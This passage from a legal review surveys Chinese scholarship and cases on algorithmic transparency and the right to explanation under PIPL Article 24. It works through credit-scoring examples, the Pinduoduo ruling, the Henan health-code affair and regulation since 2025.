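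Xu's abstract lists a right to explanation among the substitutes for disclosure, but in the body of the article Xu says that whether clients should have such a right still needs thorough argument. Xu does hold that designers have a duty to explain an algorithm's logic to public authorities. Xu also recommends that China learn from American credit law, which, as Xu describes it, lets consumers see how a data file affected their credit score and correct errors in the file. That would give the refused borrower most of what she needs. Xu seems to accept a right to explanation in credit, where the case for it is clearest, while hesitating over a general right.

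### Trust as a foundation

Ding published "Automated Decision-Making Based on Trust: Rethinking the Principles and Rebuilding the Institution of the Right to Algorithmic Explanation" (title translated) in the journal *China Legal Science* in 2022. The focus on trust fits his argument elsewhere that individuals struggle to exercise data rights. If they do, it isn't realistic to expect each of them to supervise the algorithms used to judge them. People deal with doctors and banks without understanding everything they do, and an explanation might help sustain that kind of relationship.

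Huang Weiwen (2025), in *算法信任的法律性质*, cites Ding's article for the idea that algorithmic rights and accountability are procedural rather than substantive. A procedural right entitles a person to a fair process but does not guarantee a particular outcome. In the lender's case, the borrower could ask why it refused her and get a proper answer, but could not insist on the loan or on understanding every step of the calculation. The required answer could also reasonably vary with the context, since a process that is fair for a mortgage would be excessive for a video feed.

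Huang thinks that Chinese lawyers have not been clear about what algorithmic trust is, and rejects three accounts of it. One equates trust with a feeling of confidence. Huang objects that a company could produce that feeling by deceiving people or deleting bad news, which the law ought to condemn. This is a danger for any theory that values explanations because they build trust, since a lender could write a letter that reassured applicants without helping them find a mistake.

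Another account equates trust with the reliability of the algorithm or the acceptability of its results. Huang replies that people still distrust self-driving cars that are much safer than human drivers, and that good results do not show that an algorithm is working towards a proper goal. The remaining account, for which Huang cites Ding on procedure, holds that people can trust an algorithm if they can trust the laws governing it, including rights to transparency and explanation. Huang accepts that such laws may be necessary for trust but denies that trust consists of them. He compares them to sunlight and water, which are necessary for life, whereas living things are made of proteins and nucleic acids. Besides, ordinary users may be able to rely on the law, but lawmakers still have to decide what makes an algorithm trustworthy.

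Huang's own definition describes a relationship between a user A and a system B, which includes the people who design, run and audit the software. A trusts B to do X when A has good reason to believe that:

- B is able to do X;
- B does X in order to achieve the goal G that A expects;
- B has responded reasonably to A about both its ability and its purpose.

A traveller who trusts a navigation service to find the quickest route, for instance, needs some reason to think that it can, and that it isn't sending drivers past its advertisers' shops. The law should therefore protect the service's ability, its intention and the user's knowledge of both. Huang would first require providers to give users a simple way to get direct evidence. Where users lack the skill to check, or checking would be too burdensome, providers should rely on outside guarantees such as expert access, public audits and government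 supervision.

This is only a limited threat to Ding's case. Explanation can be very useful even if it is only a means of supporting trust, and Huang's requirement of simple access to evidence comes close to requiring explanation. The practical difference is how flexible the law may be. Huang says that legislators can adjust a merely necessary condition to suit the circumstances, but must always secure a constitutive element. The law would then have to ensure that users in every context have some way to know what an algorithm can do, and for what purpose. But Huang lets audits substitute for direct evidence, so the borrower is still not guaranteed an explanation addressed to her.

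Lending also raises a difficulty for Huang's definition. Huang treats the user as someone who entrusts a task to the algorithm's provider. This describes the traveller well, but the borrower has entrusted nothing to the credit score. The lender uses it to avoid bad loans, and she may have no choice about being scored. Huang writes that people who have no choice are relying on something rather than trusting it. He could answer that the law should require fairness and reciprocity where interests conflict, a standard he does propose. But the case for explanation would then rest mainly on fairness rather than trust. A borrower who suspects that the lender has treated her badly has as much use for an explanation as one who trusts the lender, and probably more.

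The idea of trust has spread from individual rights to proposals for a general AI law. Wang Yi (2026) argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that China should enact such a law with the purpose of building trust, because legislators otherwise get stuck trading efficiency, safety and innovation against one another. Wang Yi counts algorithmic black boxes among the causes of distrust and wants rules that fit the context. A statute with that purpose might encourage judges to read explanation duties generously, though Huang's warning about reassuring letters would apply to it too.

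### How far this is from Shen

Ding, Zhang Linghan and Shen largely agree about compulsory disclosure. Shen shares Ding's four objections to it, and Zhang describes algorithms as trade secrets, which is one of the obstacles Shen lists. Ding would write specific rules for disclosure in specific settings, and he could accept the auxiliary role that Shen gives transparency. Ding's name for his goal, "accountable algorithms", also sounds like Shen's.

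Shen prefers accountability after the event, with exceptions such as voting machines, while Ding does not rank the tools until he knows the setting. Ding's doubts about anti-discrimination rules also create a problem for Shen. To hold the lender responsible for a discriminatory result, a court must decide whether refusing the applicant with the career break was discriminatory, and accountability does not supply a standard for deciding that.

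Zhang Linghan argues that people need explanations before they can hold anyone to account, whereas Shen treats explanation as one of several tools for accountability. Shen relies on courts, but by Zhang Linghan's account the victims of algorithmic tyranny don't know enough to sue.

The disagreement is clearest when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the borrower really did miss the payment, the formula is lawful, and the lender turns her down without giving a reason. There is then no harmful result for Shen's accountability to address. Zhang Linghan's argument still has some force, because the borrower cannot tell whether the refusal was correct. Zhang Xin's appeal to autonomy goes further, since it would give her a claim to reasons even if they could not change the outcome. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, calls this kind of benefit the "endogenous value" of transparency, meaning its effect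 on people's freedom and dignity through the process itself. Shen's test compares the burden of a rule with the harm it prevents, so this value would affect the result only if he counted being left without reasons as a harm.

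## How have later scholars and the courts responded?

In 2020, a year after Shen's critique, the legal scholar Wang Qinghua published an article on the many dimensions of algorithmic transparency and its relation to accountability. Shen had already listed an earlier article by Wang among works that favour transparency. An Jincheng, whose 2023 article replies to Shen much more fully, cites Wang's 2020 article for the view that transparency is very important and Shen's for the view that it does almost nothing. The second citation is a little unfair to Shen, who gave transparency a supporting role.

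Like Shen and Zhang Linghan, An teaches at China University of Political Science and Law. In the reply, An answers Shen by name only on whether transparency is necessary, and directs the technical argument at another scholar, Chen Jinghui. The only work of Shen's that An cites is the 2019 article, so the reply includes no answer from Shen to his critics.

### Does transparency have value in itself?

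An accepts that another tool could replace transparency if transparency only served to prove violations or improve models. But An replies to Shen that the process of being open has four further benefits, which would be lost if the law relied on something else.

One is communication. People develop partly by learning how others see them and adjusting, and some of those judgments now come from a bank's credit system. An's example is a borrower who doesn't know how the system assesses her and gets no feedback after a refusal, so she cannot adjust. An also mentions the film *The Story of Qiu Ju*, whose heroine persists with a grievance because she wants someone to hear her and explain.

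Transparency also helps people to reason. An cites a 1983 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court, which held that people who lack the relevant information are much less free to decide. For instance, shoppers may not realise that a platform has studied their habits to offer them more credit than they can repay. The third benefit is trust. An thinks that secrecy leads some people to fear algorithms and others to worship them. Finally, transparency makes it possible to supervise the powerful. An takes this idea from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching, and applies it to the people who control algorithms.

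The last two are weaker replies to Shen than An suggests. Openness may reduce trust, and should when people learn something bad. Supervision through reputation is also a means to an end, so another tool could in principle replace it. Communication and reason are harder to replace, because an auditor can correct the borrower's file without telling her anything.

These are arguments for explaining things to people, but Shen was attacking compulsory disclosure of code. An agrees that most people cannot read source code and that publishing it does little for their freedom or dignity.

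### Boeing and Meituan

Shen and An draw opposite conclusions from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Shen argues they show that openness can't prevent failures that arise when a program runs in real flying conditions. An points out that the pilots' manual never mentioned MCAS, the automatic anti-stall system involved, and asks how pilots could work with a system they didn't know existed.

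Both can be right, because the pilots needed a page in the manual, and that is very different from publishing the code to the world. But Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, and the second happened anyway. MCAS could still act on a false reading from a single sensor, and Boeing had to redesign it. The crashes therefore support a duty to tell operators what a system does, but also Shen's view that telling them isn't enough.

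An's other main example is Meituan, the food delivery company whose algorithm reportedly put riders under dangerous time pressure. An argues that legal liability would have been hard to establish, and that transparency solved the problem because Meituan voluntarily disclosed and improved the algorithm to protect its public image.

An's source is the 2020 magazine investigation of delivery riders, which came out before the PIPL and the rules on recommendation algorithms existed. Journalists exposed the effects on riders, and the company disclosed its method afterwards. Press exposure therefore seems to have been the main reason for the disclosure, and we can learn little from the example about a legal duty of transparency. It also gives Shen little support, since by An's account the courts would have struggled to hold Meituan liable. Pressure from the press also wouldn't help everyone. Millions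 of people see delivery riders every day, whereas a lender that wrongly refuses one borrower is unlikely to make the news.

### Can anyone explain an opaque model?

An rejects the claim that transparency is technically impossible, partly because many models are open by nature. People can observe a model if they can easily see how it works and check it for mistakes, decompose it if they can explain each input, setting and step, and simulate it if they could do the calculation themselves. The invented lender's one-line formula passes all three tests, and so does a small decision tree. But engineers often combine many trees to improve accuracy, and then nobody could work through the result by hand. K-means, a method that sorts data into groups, is easy to observe, but people can't decompose it because it starts from randomly chosen points. An says that open models are far more widely used than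 black boxes, but gives no figures.

Post hoc explanation approximates, after the fact, why an opaque model gave a particular output. One method, counterfactual explanation, involves changing the inputs slightly and rerunning the model to find what would have reversed the decision. For example, a lender can tell an applicant "You would have passed with an income of 16,000 yuan" without understanding how the model works internally.

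An also recommends a tool based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. The tool uses them to divide the gap between the borrower's score and that of a reference applicant. Suppose the reference applicant earns 12,000 yuan a month, has spent six years in the job and has never missed a payment, for a score of 640. Suppose also that the lender has added a rule that takes 60 points off the score of anyone who has missed a payment and has spent less than five years in the job. The borrower's score falls from 580 to 520, 120 below the reference applicant's.

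Her higher income adds 20 points, so the other two factors must account for −140. To divide this, swap the reference applicant's details for hers one at a time:

- If the missed payment goes in first, it costs 40 points. The shorter time in the job then costs 100, because it also triggers the new rule.
- If the time in the job goes in first, it costs 40, and the missed payment costs 100.

The Shapley value is the average over every possible order, which is −70 for each. The three values add up to the gap: 20 − 70 − 70 = −120.

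An treats the Shapley tool as a way of producing counterfactuals, but the two methods measure different things. If the borrower got the missed payment removed, her score would rise by 100 to 620, and she would pass. If she took the Shapley value of −70 to mean that a correction would add 70 points, she would expect 590 and might not bother to seek one. The values also depend on the reference. If it were someone who had also spent four years in the job, her missed payment would count for −100 and her time in the job for nothing. The lender could therefore change its stated reasons by choosing a different reference, without changing the model or the decision.

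These figures are exact because the formula is known. For a large model, the software usually has to estimate them, often by running the model on invented applicants. Some of these applicants could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in one job. A lender that wanted to hide discrimination could build a model that recognised the invented applicants and treated them fairly. Another method An describes fits a simple model to part of the complex one, so the explanation is only as good as the fit.

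An acknowledges that these methods give only approximations. They refute the claim that nobody can learn anything about a black box, but they don't guarantee that the explanation a particular borrower receives is accurate. A practical advantage of counterfactuals is that a court-appointed expert could rerun the saved model with the one change and see whether the lender's statement was true.

### Soft, intermediate and strict duties

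An would make a transparency duty stronger if its main purpose is to protect freedom and dignity, and more flexible if complying depends on the technology. The scheme has three levels:

| Strength | Duties | How the law would enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Designing more open models; publishing source code | Comply, or explain why not |
| Intermediate | Explaining decisions; filing details with regulators; impact assessments; audits | Strict procedure, flexible content |
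| Strict | Telling people that an algorithm is in use and what its risks are | Cancelling official decisions; product liability for companies |

An puts source code at the soft level because compulsory publication could expose trade secrets and help people game the system. These are two of Shen's objections, and An largely agrees with him about transparency as Shen defined it.

The right to explanation is based on a shareholder's right to inspect a company's accounts. The company must reply within 15 days and give reasons if it refuses, and the shareholder can go to court. Similarly, a borrower would ask in writing for specific information, and the lender would have to answer by a deadline. The lender could decline to explain the technical details of the whole model if it gave a good reason. But it could not normally refuse to tell the borrower why she got this result, what would change it,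 what similar applicants are like, or whether her case is too unusual for the system to judge accurately.

This would fill much of the gap in Article 24, which An considers too general to apply without further rules. It is less clear why the content of impact assessments and audits should be so flexible, since a company could leave out anything embarrassing. When An registered on the official algorithm filing system, the fields for the model and its training data were optional.

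In *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究*, Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (2024) also argue that complete transparency is unrealistic and favor limited transparency suited to each setting. They would rely mainly on administrative regulation, including penalties for improper disclosure, so their proposal depends less on individuals making requests.

### What the courts have decided

The best-known case concerns Pinduoduo, a shopping platform that offered users a free phone if they could cut its price to zero within 24 hours, mainly by having friends click to help. A user surnamed Liu paid 9.9 yuan for an "acceleration pack", which took 0.03 yuan off the price. Liu sued the platform's operator for fraud, demanding a refund and 500 yuan in punitive damages. According to 新民晚报 (2022), a Shanghai newspaper, the city's Changning District Court ruled on the case on July 5, 2022.

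The court rejected the fraud claim. Liu had not proved that the company sent all six of the allegedly misleading messages before the purchase, and an ordinary consumer would not think that a speed-up pack guaranteed success. But the court found that progress messages such as "99.1% already cut" were imprecise, and that the link to the rules was inconvenient. It held that the company had infringed Liu's right to know under consumer and e-commerce law, and awarded Liu 400 yuan for time, effort, social contacts and legal costs.

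According to An, what appears to be the same suit was an attempt to make Pinduoduo disclose its discount algorithm. The reported judgment does not order disclosure or mention Article 24. The court held the company liable for the effects of what users saw on the screen, much as Shen recommends. But it found that the company had failed to inform people clearly, which also supports part of An's argument.

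Few reported judgments deal with the explanation clause of Article 24. Other algorithm disputes reach Chinese institutions. A Beijing government collection of 46 technology-law cases, *科技法治典型案例集*, covers differential treatment by platform algorithms, but that is a complaint about results rather than a request for an explanation. Many disputes may also end before judgment. Liu Xinyu, a lawyer interviewed by 新民周刊 (2023), said that a platform likely to lose would rather settle than have a judgment against it, for instance by offering five or ten free flights to a customer it had overcharged for one. One woman who consulted Liu suspected that a video platform had tagged her dancing as sexually suggestive and sent it to people who wanted such material. The lawyers thought that the tags and the logic behind them would be hard to obtain. She needed an explanation to bring a case, which is close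 to Zhang Linghan's point about people who can't sue because they don't know enough.

### How judges might apply Article 24

In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024), Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen, two members of the Changning court, find Article 24 vague and say that judges lack consistent rules for applying it. They propose a four-part test for reviewing claims to an explanation: whether the decision had a major effect, whether the explanation's content is lawful and reasonable, whether it is detailed enough for the setting, and what liability follows under ordinary civil law.

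A refused mortgage would presumably pass the first part of the test, while a poor song recommendation would not. Platform penalties are harder to judge, since losing an account for a day might be trivial for one user and costly for another who earns a living from it. The test gives judges an order for their questions, but they still have to decide how much detail each setting requires. It is also only a journal proposal and binds nobody. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* points out that even the "typical cases" Chinese courts publish only give guidance.

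Article 24 doesn't mention trade secrecy. In An's view, a lender could withhold details of the model but not the reasons for an individual result, so secrecy would be at most a partial defence. The EU Court of Justice addressed this conflict in its February 2025 ruling on credit scoring, as Clyde & Co's *ECJ Ruling on Automated Decision-Making and Data Subject Access* (2025) notes. Under the ruling, a company that relies on trade secrecy should give the information to the court or data protection authority, which then assesses how much the individual may see, according to Ísland.is' *Obligation to inform in automatic decision-making* (2025). Chinese judges don't have to follow this procedure, but it would protect the lender's formula from competitors without letting the lender decide what counts as a secret.

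### Refusal and liability

In an article on the right to refuse a fully automated decision, *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径*, Wang Yuan (2022) interprets European law as making human intervention a duty of the company. In China, the individual has to ask for it, which in Wang's view puts less of a burden on the AI industry.

Wang Yuan argues that people can use this right before and during a decision, not only afterwards. But a borrower can refuse in advance only if she knows that a program will decide, which gives some support to An's view that notice should be the strictest duty. Because the right covers only fully automated decisions, a lender could try to avoid it by adding a clerk who approves whatever the program recommends.

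Wang Yegang (2022) argues in *个人信息处理者算法自动化决策致害的民事责任* that a company should be responsible for harm caused by its automated decisions, because the algorithm is only a tool that the company chose to use and the company controls the results. The victim can therefore sue for breach of contract or in tort. Like Shen's accountability, this does not depend on anyone understanding how the model works. It also helps to answer how platforms should be liable for harm from automated decisions, which Guodong Du of China Justice Observer thought the PIPL had left open.

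Proving what caused the harm is still difficult, especially if a data broker, a scoring company and a lender all handled the borrower's file. Yao Zhuqin (2025), in *自动化决策算法中的个人信息侵权因果关系认定*, suggests borrowing a rule for cases where several people jointly create a danger. The borrower would have to show that the companies' conduct together caused her loss, and the burden of proof would then shift to the companies. She would not have to identify which company introduced the error, but she would still need some evidence that an error occurred.

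### Decisions by the state

Article 24 also applies to the government. In *China*, a survey of the country's law on automated administrative decisions, Wang Xixin (2026) explains that Article 33 of the PIPL subjects state bodies to the law and that no special provision exempts their automated decisions. People should therefore be able to ask an agency for an explanation, or refuse to let a program decide alone. But according to Wang, no citizen has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision.

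In the best-known scandal, in 2022, local officials in Henan province used the COVID-19 health code system to restrict the movement of people who planned to protest about a banking fraud, by turning their codes red. After a public outcry, a few low-ranking officials were demoted. Wang Xixin writes that the affair left the impression that the PIPL was more or less powerless against the state.

An explanation of the health code algorithm would not have helped the protesters much. Officials had abused the system, so an accurate account of its normal rules would not have described what happened in their case. Shen had warned about this gap between published rules and what officials do. But his preferred remedy, accountability after the event, didn't achieve much in Henan either.

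Courts also use algorithms. Chen Jinglin (2025) argues in *司法自动化决策的纾困原理与算法解释权路径展开* that when a court automates part of a decision, people should have a right to explanation throughout the process, from before the decision until after it.

### What regulators have done since 2025

Regulators have been more active than litigants, but little of what they have done resembles an individual explanation. In August 2025, Beijing's regulator told platforms to publicly disclose, in general terms, how their algorithms work, but did not ask for their code. The January 2026 "negative list" for delivery, ride-hailing and travel platforms targets unfair prices and excessive penalties, so it is closer to accountability for results.

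The compliance audits that began under detailed rules in May 2025 only partly fit Shen's emphasis on ex post regulation. He counted auditability as an ex post tool, but an auditor can check an algorithm before anyone complains. In 2024, Wang Menglu had recommended adding algorithmic audits to China's rules and strengthening both public and private enforcement. Wang also describes how regulators tackled bad data directly in the first quarter of 2022, when they fined 21 banking institutions 87.6 million yuan for data governance and reporting problems, including giving inaccurate data to financial regulators. Those fines did not depend on a customer asking why a bank had refused a loan, but they did not correct any particular customer's file.

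A national standard on automated decisions that use personal information took effect on October 1, 2025. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) reports that it contains security requirements for algorithms, generating the features they use and making decisions, with special requirements for settings such as education. The "T" in its number, *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025), marks it as a recommended standard, so companies don't have to follow it unless another rule or a contract requires it. A judge could still use it as evidence of what a careful lender ought to do.
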